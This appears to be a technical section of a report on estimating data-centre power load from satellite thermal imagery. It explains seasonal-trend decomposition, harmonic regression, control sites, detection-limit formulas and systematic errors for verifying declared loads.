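A convincing test would need a period when the building is complete but the servers are off. Suppose the builders finish the roof and paving in January, and the operator switches on the servers in October. Because construction would have changed the surface by January, a lasting temperature rise starting in October, especially at night, would be good evidence of server heat once the analyst had used a control site to correct for the weather. The analyst would need to know when the servers started drawing power, because a directory's opening date may refer to something else.

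Old buildings converted into data centres offer another version of this test, since most of the roof and paving is already there. One of Masley's readers suggested Google's data centre in Mayes County, Oklahoma, which the reader says is inside a former bottling plant. Another comment says that a check of the site with similar NASA data found mostly random variation and no visible change. This is weak evidence because the comment gives no method or figures. A small effect could also have been missed because the pixels are 1 km wide, and at that scale even the hypothetical 100 MW site adds only 0.2 K.

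A dose-response relationship, in which warming increases with the site's electrical load, would provide a different kind of evidence. Under the assumptions used for the imaginary site, each additional 10 MW should raise the average surface temperature of a 500 m cell by about 0.08 K. Comparing large and small data centres could mislead, because sites with larger loads usually have larger roofs, and sunlight alone could produce a similar trend. Analysts would need to compare buildings of similar size with different loads, or follow one building as its load changed.

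Most sites in the preprint warmed by 1.5 to 2.4 °C. Masley expects their power draw to vary enormously, so such a narrow range is hard to reconcile with a dose-response relationship. He acknowledges that building size also varies a lot, so the range is hard to reconcile with his own explanation too.

The Tokyo study is the strongest later work because it uses control sites and separates day from night. Its night result suggests that any server effect was small at those twelve sites. The Arizona study covers too few sites to establish how warming depends on load, and it measured air temperature, which can behave quite differently from roof temperature. Testing how warming depends on load would require metered loads, which no published study of surface temperature appears to have used. A large new campus would suit such a test well, since its load may climb by tens of megawatts while the roof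 and paving stay the same.

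## Separating load from season and weather

A surface that warms by 0.5 K when a data centre goes from half to full load may also warm by more than 20 K between January and July. To see the first change, an analyst has to remove the second, along with the weather on the day of each image. The usual starting point is to treat each measurement as a sum:

observed temperature = yearly cycle + slow trend + weather + effect of load + error

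The yearly cycle is caused mainly by the sun. The trend covers lasting changes, such as a warming climate or a new car park next door. Weather is the difference between a day's temperature and the normal temperature for its date. The error includes sensor noise and retrieval error.

A satellite measures only the combined thermal signal from load, season, weather and any background trend. To separate them, the analyst relies on the seasonal cycle repeating each year, the trend changing slowly, and neighbouring sites sharing the same weather. The load has no typical pattern, because it changes whenever the operator decides. If it repeats every year or rises slowly, no statistical method can distinguish it from the seasonal cycle or the trend without further information.

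The effects of load, season and weather on temperature don't strictly add together. *Cloud Performance Decomposition for Long-Term Performance Engineering* (2026), a study of cloud computing performance, points out that the components of a series sometimes multiply instead. Wind multiplies the effect of load in a data centre, since a breeze that cools the coils reduces the temperature excess produced by a given load. Adding the components is a reasonable approximation as long as the wind and the cooling settings don't vary too much.

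### Seasonal-trend decomposition step by step

Seasonal-trend decomposition (STL), which Robert Cleveland and three co-authors published in 1990, remains one of the most widely used ways to split a series of this kind. It divides the series into a seasonal part, a trend and a remainder, with no separate component for weather or load. *Seasonal-Trend Time Series Decomposition on Graphics Processing Units* (Serykh, Oehmcke and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail and applies it to midday air temperatures around the world.

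The basic tool is loess, a form of local regression. To smooth the value at one date, loess takes the q nearest observations and weights each by (1 − u³)³, where u is its distance from the date divided by the distance of the farthest one. The farthest observation gets a weight of zero, and one half as far away gets 0.67. Loess then fits a line or a simple curve to the weighted observations, uses the fitted value at that date as the smoothed value, and repeats the process for the next date. A larger q gives a smoother result.

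STL uses loess in an inner loop that alternates between season and trend. For a monthly series, each pass has four steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend, which is zero on the first pass.
2. Collect all the Januaries into one short series, all the Februaries into another, and so on. Smooth each with loess and put the values back in date order.
3. Use moving averages and another loess to extract any slow drift left in the result, and subtract it. What remains is the seasonal part.
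4. Subtract the seasonal part from the original series and smooth the rest with loess. This gives a new trend for the next pass.

Each pass uses the improved estimate of the trend to refine the estimate of the season, and vice versa. Two passes are usually enough, according to the manual for the statistical software R (R Project's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*).

An outer loop limits the damage from outliers, such as a reading that a thin cloud made too cold. It subtracts the season and the trend from the data to get the remainder r at each date, and then calculates a weight

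w = (1 − (|r|/h)²)²

where h is six times the median size of the remainder. Any observation with a remainder larger than h gets a weight of zero. If the median is 1 K, a reading that is 3 K off gets a weight of 0.56 and one that is 7 K off has no influence on the next round. A 0.5 K load effect keeps almost its full weight.

R runs this outer loop only if the analyst asks for a robust fit, and then for 15 rounds. Software versions also differ slightly. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, the original program had a bug in the median it used for these weights. Two parties to an agreement who ran "STL" on the same images could therefore get slightly different answers, so they would do well to settle on one program and its settings beforehand.

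The analyst also has to choose the widths of the smoothing windows. In a monthly series, the seasonal window is the number of years over which STL smooths the values for each calendar month. The R manual, citing Cleveland and his co-authors, says this number should be odd and at least seven, but many of the large AI sites are less than seven years old. Images from before construction don't help much because the site had a different surface then. For a young site, the practical choice is R's "periodic" setting, which takes a simple average for each calendar month and so gives every year the same seasonal cycle.

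With a seasonal window of 7, R's default trend window is 23 months, which is 1.5 × 12 / (1 − 1.5/7) rounded up to the next odd number. Serykh and colleagues used a trend window of 20 years, which suits a study of climate but would flatten a load change lasting a year or two until it was almost invisible.

### Where a load change ends up

Suppose the load of the imaginary 100 MW site doubles from 50 to 100 MW on 1 July and stays there. The trend rises by 0.5 K, but gradually. With a 23-month window, each trend value depends on data from about ten months either side, so the trend starts to rise about ten months before the load does and levels off about ten months after. It would be poor evidence of whether the load rose in March or in July. If the record ends soon after the change, a lasting increase in load is hard to distinguish from a few warm months.

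A lasting step in the trend also need not come from the load, since a repainted roof would produce the same ramp.

A short change in load ends up mostly in the remainder. If the site runs at full load for a single March, that month's remainder includes most of the extra 0.5 K, mixed with the effects of weather and measurement error, which are usually larger. A little also goes into the seasonal part. In a five-year record with a fixed seasonal cycle, the March value is the average of five Marches, so it rises by 0.1 K. The remainder for March therefore changes by 0.4 K in the year of full load and by −0.1 K in each of the other years.

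STL assigns a load that repeats at the same time each year to the seasonal component. If an operator runs the site at full load every winter and half load every summer, neither the trend nor the remainder shows anything unusual. This is useful for removing the extra power that cooling takes every summer, which an analyst interested in computing would want to exclude. But an operator who knew the method could hide undeclared work by scheduling it for the same months each year.

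That trick works best if the schedule is as old as the record, since otherwise the first winter of extra heat would stand out. Comparison with a similar building might also reveal it, because the extra heat would make the site's yearly temperature range 0.5 K narrower than its neighbour's. But two roofs can easily differ by more than that because of colour, for example.

### Clouds and uneven dates

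STL takes one value per month, or per other interval the analyst chooses. The R version stops with an error if any value is missing. The version Serykh and colleagues describe filters out missing values before smoothing, so it can run with gaps, but the remaining values still have to fit a regular calendar.

Satellites rarely provide a full series of clear images. *ISLAND* (Liu, Panakkal and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 35% of Landsat images worldwide have data missing because of cloud, and notes that most cities are cloudier by day than the surrounding countryside. *Opportunities and Challenges of Spaceborne Sensors in Delineating Land Surface Temperature Trends* (Ahmed, Ghaderpour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Landsat 5 archive held between 218 and 432 images for each of six places around the world, out of about 668 that the satellite could have taken. Many of the archived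 images were cloudy.

Landsat's record of clear images has gaps even in sunny places. Fu and Weng (2015), in *Temporal Dynamics of Land Surface Temperature From Landsat TIR Time Series Images*, collected 82 cloud-free images of Los Angeles County from 2000 to 2010, so at least 50 of the 132 months had none of these images. Today's two Landsat satellites pass twice as often as one did, but a data centre in a cloudier place could still easily go a whole winter without a clear image.

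Images grouped by month can still differ in temperature because of their dates within the month. Fu and Weng found that the yearly cycle in developed areas had an amplitude of 11.7 K. A surface that swings 12 K either side of its yearly average warms by about 0.2 K a day in spring, so two and a half days of spring warm it as much as the change from half to full load. If the only clear image in April falls on the 3rd one year and on the 28th the next, the second will be about 5 K warmer with no change at the site.

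Ahmed and colleagues used temperatures recorded at Calgary airport on 1 July 1984, 16 July 1997 and 31 July 2011, as if a satellite had provided clear images on those dates, and found a warming trend of 0.08 °C a year. The full July record showed a warming trend half as large, and the record for all months showed a slight cooling.

One response is to fill the gaps. The method in USGS's *Improving Temporal Frequency of Landsat Surface Temperature Products Using the Gap-Filling Algorithm* (2023) picks 100 pixels from areas where neighbouring satellite tracks overlap, which have more images, and favours those with a seasonal pattern similar to the target pixel's. It uses clear days to work out how the target's temperature relates to theirs, then predicts the missing value from their temperatures. It does this ten times with different pixels and keeps the median. Liu and colleagues combine two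 estimates, one from nearby pixels with the same type of land cover and one from images taken at other times.

Both methods were made to map the heat of whole cities. They have a serious drawback for measuring load because they fill gaps largely with data from other times or places. If cloud hides a data centre in the week its load doubles, the USGS method predicts roughly the temperature the site would have had at its usual load. The method of Liu and colleagues may fill in the roof's temperature with that of nearby warehouses. The American land-cover map it uses came out only every three years, so a new data centre could still be classed as farmland.

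Filled values can help STL estimate the yearly cycle, but an analyst should drop them before judging the load because they are not measurements of the site.

### Methods that accept uneven dates

Harmonic regression avoids the calendar problem by fitting sine and cosine waves to the exact date of each image:

temperature = a + bt + Σ [cₙ cos(2πnt/365.25) + dₙ sin(2πnt/365.25)]

Here t is the date in days, a + bt is the trend, and the sum usually runs over n = 1, 2 and 3. The first pair of waves gives a simple yearly cycle, and the others adjust its shape, for example when the surface warms faster in spring than it cools in autumn. The USGS algorithm uses this formula to clean up its training pixels.

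An analyst who knows when the load is supposed to have changed can add a step to the formula, a term that is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The step's coefficient directly estimates the temperature change, without the 20-month ramp that STL produces. If the date is unknown, the analyst can try many dates, but each additional date makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance.

Comparing methods for removing the season is also sensible. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025), a study of satellite vegetation records, removes the season with a three-wave harmonic fit and repeats the analysis with STL as a check. A load change that appears with only one of the two methods is probably at least partly due to the choice of method.

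The Lomb-Scargle periodogram fits a wave at each of many trial periods and shows how much of the variation each one explains. It works with unevenly spaced dates. Fu and Weng applied it to their 82 images of Los Angeles and found a cycle of 362 days, which confirms that the method can detect the known yearly cycle. For a data centre, it would be more useful for finding cycles that the sun does not cause, such as lower load at weekends. Landsat is poorly timed for detecting a weekly cycle because its two satellites together pass every eight days. Each image therefore falls one weekday later than the last, and a weekly pattern looks like a 56-day cycle.

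Break-detection methods estimate when a series changed. BFAST (Breaks For Additive Season and Trend) splits a series much as STL does, but it fits the trend as straight segments and tests whether the data justify a break between them. CCDC (Continuous Change Detection and Classification) fits a harmonic formula to past clear images and uses it to predict the next ones. It reports a change when several images in a row differ from the prediction by a wide margin, commonly three times the typical error of the fit.

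Scientists designed these methods mainly to detect large changes to the land, such as deforestation. If the typical error is 1.5 K, a margin of three times that is 4.5 K, or nine times the effect of doubling the imaginary site's load. Lowering the margin would catch smaller changes but also cause more false alarms. BFAST is better suited to detecting a small, lasting shift because it pools many observations from before and after the shift.

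### How accurate the methods are

The main published tests on surface temperature, real or simulated, are as follows.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split into season and trend | Simulated Landsat temperatures | Errors of up to 0.6 K |
| Lomb-Scargle (Fu and Weng) | Number of images cut from 82 to 60 | Length of the yearly cycle off by no more than 5 days |
| Straight line, ignoring the season (Ahmed and colleagues) | One million simulated series, up to 60% of values removed | Trend error of 0.031 °C a year |
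| Season and trend fitted together (Ahmed and colleagues) | The same series | Trend error of 0.014 °C a year |
| Gap filling (USGS) | City land in and around Atlanta, 2016, against MODIS | Error of 4.2 °C |
| Gap filling (Liu and colleagues) | Simulation | Error of 1.7 to 2.6 K |
| Gap filling (Liu and colleagues) | Four ground stations | Error of 3.9 to 4.8 K |

The first row comes from *Multi-Timescale Dynamics of Land Surface Temperature* (2015), a thesis on Los Angeles County. An error of up to 0.6 K is good for most purposes, but it is slightly larger than the 0.5 K that matters here. The thesis also applied its method to 82 real images and estimated that urbanisation caused 0.2 to 0.8 K of warming. Fu and Weng, also using 82 images of the county from the same years, report a difference of up to 1.1 K between urban and other land over the decade. The two may define the effect differently,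 but even a 0.3 K difference due to definition would matter a good deal when estimating load.

In Ahmed and colleagues' simulations, fitting season and trend together more than halved the error. An error of 0.014 °C a year comes to only 0.07 °C over five years, but the simulated series were ideal for the method. Their yearly cycle was a perfect sine wave and their noise was independent from month to month, whereas real warm spells can last for weeks and real retrieval errors can depend on the season.

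The errors for gap filling are several times the size of the load effect, but not all of that error comes from the filling. MODIS averages over a much larger area than Landsat, and ordinary Landsat temperatures have their own retrieval errors. USGS also calculates an uncertainty for each filled value, but warns that it measures how stable the prediction is, not how accurate it is.

None of these tests involved a data centre. A search of preprints published since January 2025 found none that used STL to recover a data centre's load from its surface temperatures, and so found no error figure for this use. *Cloud Performance Decomposition* comes closest, applying STL to records of cloud service performance. Older or commercial work may exist.

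### Regression on the weather

Once the season is out of the way, the largest disturbance is usually the day's weather. An analyst can estimate its effect by regression on measurements for the hour of the satellite's pass, each expressed as a departure from normal for the date:

temperature departure = a + b₁ (air temperature) + b₂ (sunlight) + b₃ (wind) + b₄ (humidity) + effect of load + error

Warm air and sunshine make the surface warmer, and wind brings it closer to the temperature of the air. Humidity affects how fast the surface loses heat to the sky at night, how well the atmospheric correction works, and how cold a cooling tower runs. The coefficients for these effects have to come from the site's own record, because a white roof warms much less in sunshine than a black one.

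Subtracting the air temperature, as in the Gunsan substation study, is simpler than a regression but works badly because it leaves part of the seasonal variation in place. In USGS data for Atlanta, filled surface temperatures on city land followed the air temperature closely, with an r² of 0.88, meaning that a straight line explained 88% of the variation. Yet the two typically differed by 7.5 °C. At the weather station that USGS examined, the surface was warmer than the air in the warm months and cooler in the cold ones.

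Regression has its own weakness because the load also depends on the weather. Cooling equipment draws more power on hot days, so some of the load's effect varies with air temperature, and the regression removes it. This is harmless or even helpful for estimating computing, but it underestimates the total load on a hot day. The problem is worse if the operator computes more in hot weather, or shuts down during heatwaves because electricity is expensive.

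The number of images also limits how many coefficients a formula can have. A harmonic formula with three pairs of waves and a trend has eight, and adding four weather variables and a step brings the total to 13. That many could be estimated from the 82 Los Angeles images, but not from the seven or eight taken in a single year.

Another approach uses satellite measurements of the area instead of a weather station. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) predicts the temperature of each Landsat pixel from a yearly cosine wave plus a multiple of the surface temperature that a coarser source gives for the same day. The multiple varies from place to place, so it can allow for surfaces that respond strongly or weakly to the weather. The study then models the difference between this prediction and the measured temperature in order to fill gaps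 in the data. An analyst looking for load would instead search that difference for changes.

The coarse pixel should be next to the one that contains the data centre. Under the earlier assumptions, going from half to full load raises the reading of the 1 km pixel containing the data centre by about 0.1 K. If the multiple is 1, subtracting that pixel would remove a fifth of the 0.5 K effect.

### Control sites

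An analyst can also use a control site to remove the effects of season and weather without a formula. Subtracting the temperature of a similar building in the same image from the data centre's removes whatever the two share, including most of the weather effect and much of the atmospheric error.

A suitable control might be a warehouse a few kilometres away with a roof of about the same size, colour and age. It should be close enough to have the same weather, but not so close that the data centre's warm air reaches it or that Landsat blurs the two together. Its own heat output should also be steady, so a refrigerated warehouse would be a poor choice because its chillers work harder in summer, much as a data centre's do. On a campus that opens in stages, a finished building whose servers are still off would be an excellent match for the running one, if it is far enough away.

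Subtracting the control also helps when image dates are uneven. If the yearly cycles of the site and the control differ by 1 K instead of 12 K, the difference between them drifts by less than 0.02 K a day in spring, so it hardly matters whether the clear image falls on the 3rd or the 28th. It therefore makes sense to subtract the control first and fit the season to the difference rather than to the raw temperatures.

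Subtracting a control's temperature adds noise, because the control has measurement errors of its own. If each temperature has an independent error of σ, the difference has an error of σ√2. Using the average of k controls reduces this to σ√(1 + 1/k), so with four controls the error is only about 12% larger than for the site alone. Using several controls also limits the effect of a change to one of them, such as repainting. The analyst should choose the controls before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough warehouses can easily find one that makes the data centre look busy.

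### Night images and the day-night difference

Night images avoid the effect of direct sunshine, which is the main reason that two roofs with no heat source differ in temperature. The best time is shortly before dawn, when roofs and paving have lost most of the heat they stored during the day. Warm equipment should also stand out on a calm, clear night, because unheated surfaces cool by radiating heat to the cold sky while the servers keep producing it.

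Clouds are harder to recognise at night, without visible light, and a thin cloud that the software misses makes the site look too cold. The load may also be lower at night because chillers do less work in cool air. An analyst should therefore compare night images only with other night images, preferably taken at a similar hour.

The difference between day and night temperatures is a less useful measure of load than it seems. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre might have a narrow daily temperature range, but a site that runs constantly and is 1 K warmer than when idle, both day and night, has the same range as an idle one. The range shrinks only if the same heat warms the surface more at night than by day, perhaps because the air is calmer. If the excess were 1 K by day and 1.5 K at night, the range would narrow by 0.5 K.

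Other causes can easily have a larger effect on the daily temperature range. At the twelve data centres near Tokyo, the reported daytime cooling from more reflective roofs shrank the range by about 2 °C, which could have been mistaken for strong evidence of constant computing. Comparing the site's night temperature with a control's is a more direct test, because it preserves the constant part of the heat, which cancels out when night temperature is subtracted from day temperature.

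The daily temperature range is also hard to measure. Ahmed and colleagues note that the ground is usually hottest between 3 and 5 pm and coldest shortly after sunrise, and that MODIS does not pass over at either time. The measured range is therefore smaller than the true one. Ranges measured on different dates can still be compared if the satellite always passes at the same hours, but the two MODIS satellites no longer do.

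### A worked example

Landsat observes the hypothetical 100 MW site at half load in mid-April and again at full load in mid-July. The yearly cycle makes the July image 12 K warmer, and the day's weather adds another 3 K. The higher load adds 0.5 K to a 100 m pixel. Each measured temperature also has an independent local error of 0.5 K, so the difference between two of them has a typical error of 0.7 K.

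The control site shares all but 1 K of the data centre's yearly temperature cycle and nine tenths of its weather variation. Fitting a seasonal cycle to several years of differences between the two sites removes nine tenths of the remaining cycle, and regression removes two thirds of the remaining weather variation. These fractions are assumptions. The table shows, in kelvin, how much of each part remains after each step.

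| Step | Yearly cycle | Shared weather | Load change | Typical local error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July minus April | 12 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Subtract the control site | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Remove the remaining yearly cycle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Remove the remaining weather | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the raw images, the load accounts for about 3% of the difference. After the corrections, it is larger than the remaining effects of season and weather combined, but only half the size of the local error. That error rose when using a control added two more temperatures. With four controls, it would be 0.8 K.

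Without a control, the unwanted variation would be larger. If the seasonal fit left an error of 0.6 K, the largest in the Los Angeles simulation, and the weather regression left 1 K, these would combine with the local error of 0.7 K to give about 1.4 K, compared with 1.0 K in the table.

The example optimistically assumes that the record includes some Julys at half load, so the corrections leave the whole effect of the load change in place. If the site had run at full load every summer since it opened, the seasonal fit would have removed the 0.5 K along with the effect of sunshine.

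Even with the load effect intact, a single pair of images cannot reliably show a change in load. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about three pairs in ten would show the site getting cooler although its load had doubled. Averaging many images reduces the local error, so the smallest load change an analyst can detect depends on how many clear images there are.

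## The smallest change in load that can be detected

Averaging several images reduces the error because their random errors partly cancel. Let σ be the residual scatter, the typical error left in a single image after all corrections. The average of n images has an error of σ/√n. If an analyst averages n images from before a change in load and n from after it, the difference between the two averages has an error of σ√(2/n).

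The analyst also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. With a threshold of 1.96 times the error, 5% of comparisons would raise a false alarm at a site where the load had stayed the same. Some real changes would also fall below the threshold. To catch a real temperature change δ 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%, δ has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 times the error. Solving for n gives

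n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

This is about 15.7 σ²/δ² clear images on each side of the change. Doubling the scatter or halving the temperature change quadruples the number of images. A verifier who wanted a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% power would need a little more than twice as many.

The formula assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, which is optimistic when a warm spell lasts for weeks. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.3, the analyst needs nearly twice as many images. The formula also assumes that the load is steady before and after a single step change, and that the analyst knows when the change happened.

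### From half to full load at the 100 MW site

Going from half to full load at the imaginary site warms a 100 m Landsat pixel by 0.5 K. If the scatter is 1 K, the formula gives 63 clear images on each side of the change. The 1 K figure is slightly more cautious than the earlier worked example, in which one image had a local error of about 0.7 K after the analyst subtracted a control.

With a pass every eight days and half the images cloudy, the satellite collects about 23 clear images a year, so collecting 63 takes nearly three years. The site would have to run steadily at half load for that long and then at full load for just as long, and by the end the operator might well have replaced many of the chips.

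The assumed cloud cover may be too low. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) reports that cloud covers about 67% of the Earth's surface at any time. That figure includes the oceans, which are cloudier than land, but at that rate it would take more than four years to collect 63 clear images. In some months, far fewer images are clear. The USGS gap-filling study, *Improving Temporal Frequency of Landsat Surface Temperature Products* (Xian, Shi and colleagues, 2023), shows all six Landsat images of the Atlanta area from August 2016. Only one was free of cloud over the city, and it had gaps because of a fault in Landsat 7.

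Detecting the change takes far fewer images at 3.5 m resolution because many pixels lie entirely on the cooling equipment, where the same change in load shifts the measured temperature by 5 K. With an assumed scatter of 2 K, the formula gives three images on each side, but it treats the scatter, σ, as known. An analyst who had to estimate σ from the images themselves would need four on each side.

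If the scatter is twice as large as assumed, the Landsat case needs 251 images on each side, or 11 years, and the 3.5 m case needs about 10 images. The table uses the same formula to show the smallest change in load, in megawatts, that the analyst could detect at this site with a given number of images, if the temperature excess is proportional to the load.

| Clear images on each side | Landsat, σ = 1 K | Landsat, σ = 2 K | 3.5 m, σ = 2 K | 3.5 m, σ = 4 K |
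|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 100 | Over 100 | 46 | 91 |
| 12 | Over 100 | Over 100 | 23 | 46 |
| 23 (about a year of Landsat) | 83 | Over 100 | 17 | 33 |
| 63 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

With a year of Landsat images from before and after a change in load, an analyst could probably detect a drop from full load to shutdown, but not a drop from 100 MW to 50 MW. Landsat can therefore help show whether the servers at this site are running, but it is too slow to be much use for estimating how much power they draw.

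### How large the scatter really is

*End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* measured errors similar to the scatter an analyst would face. It used 52 images of the New York area from 2022, hid parts of four of them behind cloud patterns copied from other dates, and compared predictions of the hidden temperatures with the measurements. Predictions from the yearly cycle and regional weather data had a root-mean-square error of 2.24 K. Adding information from similar surfaces in the same image reduced the error to 1.34 K with a simple method and 1.01 K with a neural network. An analyst would use a control site in much the same way, so the assumed 1 K is reasonable but close to the paper's best result.

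These errors come from many pixels on four dates, whereas the analyst needs the scatter in the error for one roof over several years. A pixel that was always 1 K warmer than predicted would add to the error in the New York test, but the offset would cancel in a before-and-after comparison. However, a data centre's roof is unusual, so predictions from its surroundings may be worse than average. The scatter also seems to depend on the season. The neural network's average error was 0.50 K on the September date and 1.14 K on the June one. If that difference is typical, it would take about five June images to match the precision of one September image.

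*Daily Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction in Landsat Cross-Track Areas* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports errors of 0.73 to 0.96 K for three cities under clear skies and 0.84 to 1.62 K under heavy cloud. *Annual and diurnal temperature cycle modelling* (Pérez-Planells, Göttsche and Cermak, 2026) reports a larger error, 3.5 K on built surfaces, from fitting only the yearly and daily cycles to six years of Landsat and ECOSTRESS data for four European cities. Much of that error presumably came from weather, whose effect a control site would remove.

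The table applies the formula to each of these errors for the same 0.5 K change, again with 23 clear images a year.

| Scatter | Where it comes from | Images on each side | Years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73–0.96 K | Three cities, clear skies | 34–58 | 1.5–2.5 |
| 1 K | Assumed | 63 | 2.8 |
| 1.01 K | New York, neural network | 64 | 2.8 |
| 1.34 K | New York, simple method | 113 | 4.9 |
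| 2.24 K | New York, season and regional weather only | 315 | 14 |
| 3.5 K | Four European cities, yearly and daily cycles only | 769 | 34 |

Adding ECOSTRESS images would shorten the wait. Pérez-Planells and colleagues had 53 to 74 usable observations a year for each pixel from the two sources together. But ECOSTRESS observes at varying hours, which makes the scatter harder to reduce, and it cannot observe beyond 53.6° north or south, so it misses Scandinavia.

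The assumed 2 K has less support for 3.5 m images. It matches the sensitivity of HotSat-1 given in ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*, but that figure excludes retrieval error. The imaginary site's cooling equipment would fill about 1,600 pixels, so averaging over them would remove most of the random noise, but not an error that affects the whole image. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2, with only a midwave imager, cannot make the split-window correction needed for absolute sea temperatures. The same problem applies to roofs. A control in the same image would remove most of this image-wide error, but HotSat-1's images covered only about 3.5 by 4.5 km, so there might not be a suitable one.

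### Finding a baseline

The formula assumes that the analyst already has images of the site at a known load. No such images exist for a new site, and the analyst cannot take them retroactively.

Changes are harder still to detect at a growing campus because the load keeps changing. If the load of the imaginary site climbs steadily from 50 to 100 MW instead of jumping, detecting the climb with a straight-line fit takes about 376 Landsat images in total, three times as many as for the jump. Collecting them takes more than 16 years, and during that time the operator may add buildings, which change the surface as well as the load.

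At 3.5 m resolution, the difficulty is that few archived images exist. ESA lists only 438 HotSat-1 images for the whole world, covering at most about 7,000 km², so few data centres can appear in them even once. The standard product was a picture without temperature data, which was available only for selected images on request. UP42 now sells HotSat images that include surface brightness temperatures, so a verifier could start a baseline today. But if a site has already reached full load, the verifier can no longer get images of it at half load.

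Even with unlimited Landsat images from before the change, an analyst would need 32 clear images from after it to detect the 0.5 K step. Collecting those would take about 17 months.

An idle baseline uses images of the finished site with its servers off. It gives the temperature excess most directly, and a verifier can confirm that a site is off more easily than that it draws 50 MW. But the idle period is short. If six months pass between the completion of the roof and the first servers, the analyst gets about 11 clear Landsat images, all from one half of the year. Detecting the full 100 MW would then take another 28 images, or about 15 months. Because an idle baseline covers only zero load, it also does not show how many kelvins each megawatt adds.

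A declared-load baseline supplies that second figure, using images from a period for which the operator has stated the load. It can reveal a later departure from the declared level, but a false declaration makes later load estimates wrong too. Suppose the operator declares 50 MW while the site draws 70 MW. The analyst measures an excess of 0.7 K, attributes it to 50 MW, and concludes that each megawatt adds 0.014 K. When the site later runs at 100 MW, the analyst measures an excess of 1 K and estimates the load at 71 MW. An operator who understates the load by the same proportion from the beginning would therefore pass every later check. A few weeks of independent metering during the baseline would prevent this, although somebody would have to install a meter or inspect the existing one.

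The analyst could also compare the site with a sister building of the same design and age whose load is known. This needs no earlier record of the site, but two roofs are never quite the same, and without a record the analyst cannot separate a permanent difference between them from the effect of load. At 100 m resolution, a difference of 0.3 K between the roofs when both buildings are idle would look like a 30 MW difference in load.

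A second building of the same design may be more useful for measuring how temperature responds to load. Large cloud companies reuse their designs, so a cooperative operator could provide meter readings for one building, and the analyst could apply the measured response to a matching building elsewhere. The two sites would need a similar climate, or at least enough images in similar weather.

It would be best to measure the imaginary site first while it is idle, to set the zero point, and then for a short metered period at a known load. Both measurements are far easier to arrange before a site opens than after a dispute begins.

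### Errors that more images do not remove

All these calculations treat the scatter as random. Some errors instead stay the same in every image after a certain date, so averaging leaves them untouched. If s is the typical size of such an error in the difference between the two periods, the smallest temperature change the analyst can detect is

δ = 2.8 √(2σ²/n + s²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so δ can never fall below 2.8s. To detect the 0.5 K change in a Landsat pixel, s must be below 0.18 K. Even an s of 0.1 K raises the number of images needed on each side from 63 to 92. At 3.5 m, s only has to be below 1.8 K.

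**Roof changes.** White roofs get dirty, and operators clean them, repaint them or cover them with solar panels. If dirt lowers a roof's reflectivity by 0.05, the roof absorbs an extra 35 W/m² in mid-morning sunshine of 700 W/m². Assuming it loses 20 W/m² for each kelvin of warming, it ends up 1.75 K warmer, more than three times the effect of the extra 50 MW. A change in emissivity of only 0.003 would use up the 0.18 K allowance.

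The analyst can put a limit on the first effect, because Landsat also records the sunlight the roof reflects. But even an uncertainty of 0.01 in reflectivity corresponds to 0.35 K in this example, which is still too much. Night images largely avoid this problem. The emissivity error is harder to limit with Landsat's two thermal bands.

**Neighbouring heat sources.** A new row of cooling units next door, covering 500 m² with an excess of 10 K, would raise the temperature of a 100 m pixel by 0.5 K, which the analyst could mistake for a rise in the data centre's load. Ordinary satellite photographs can show when a neighbour installed new equipment, and a single 3.5 m thermal image can show how much of the heat is on each side of the fence. The analyst can then choose Landsat pixels farther from the neighbour or subtract an estimate of its contribution. Changes in the neighbour's own load are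 harder to correct for, since its equipment looks the same in a photograph whether it is busy or idle.

**Weather and cooling modes.** A site that switches to evaporative cooling on hot days can look cooler at the same load. Suppose it warms a Landsat pixel by 1 K when the coolers run dry and by 0.2 K when they run wet. If wet cooling appears in 20% of the images before the change and 40% afterwards, because the second period had hotter summers, the average warming falls by 0.16 K with no change in load. The analyst can avoid most of this error by comparing only images with similar air temperature and humidity. If 60% of the images qualify, collecting 63 takes over four and a half years instead of nearly three.

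Landsat can measure the site only on clear mornings, so collecting more images does not show how much power it draws on cloudy days or at night. This matters if the operator varies the load, for example to use cheap solar power. Suppose clear mornings make up a tenth of the year, and the site draws 100 MW then but 70 MW the rest of the time. Its true average is 73 MW, but even error-free Landsat estimates would average 100 MW.

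Without images from other hours, the analyst can set only very wide limits on a site's yearly average load. If the site draws 100 MW on clear mornings and cannot draw more, that average lies between 10 and 100 MW. Night images and ECOSTRESS passes at other hours would narrow the range, but cloudy hours would remain unobserved. This kind of bias can persist through years of data. In the European study, only 12% of observations fell between 11:30 and 13:30, and after six years its estimates of the largest daily temperature swing were still typically 5.7 K lower than those from MODIS. Pérez-Planells and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of images around midday and expect TRISHNA and LSTM, which will pass at about 13:00, to help.

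Small differences in the time of day at which images are taken also cause errors. In the New York study, the best reconstruction of a Landsat image was 0.83 K warmer on average than an ECOSTRESS image taken 27 minutes earlier, which the study attributes to the time difference. At that rate, a six-minute shift in the satellite's passing time would produce an error of 0.18 K. A control that warms at the same rate would cancel this error, and the analyst can check the exact time of every image.

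**Changes in processing.** USGS replaced the weather data behind its atmospheric correction in January 2024, so a long Landsat record may contain a small step at that date. Switching retrieval methods causes a larger shift, which differs between satellites. Arab and colleagues found that over their main test lakes, single-channel temperatures were warmer than split-window ones by 0.86 K for Landsat 8 but only 0.09 K for Landsat 9. These errors are easier to deal with than most, because the analyst can reprocess the whole record with one method and one source of weather data, treat the two satellites separately, and subtract a control.

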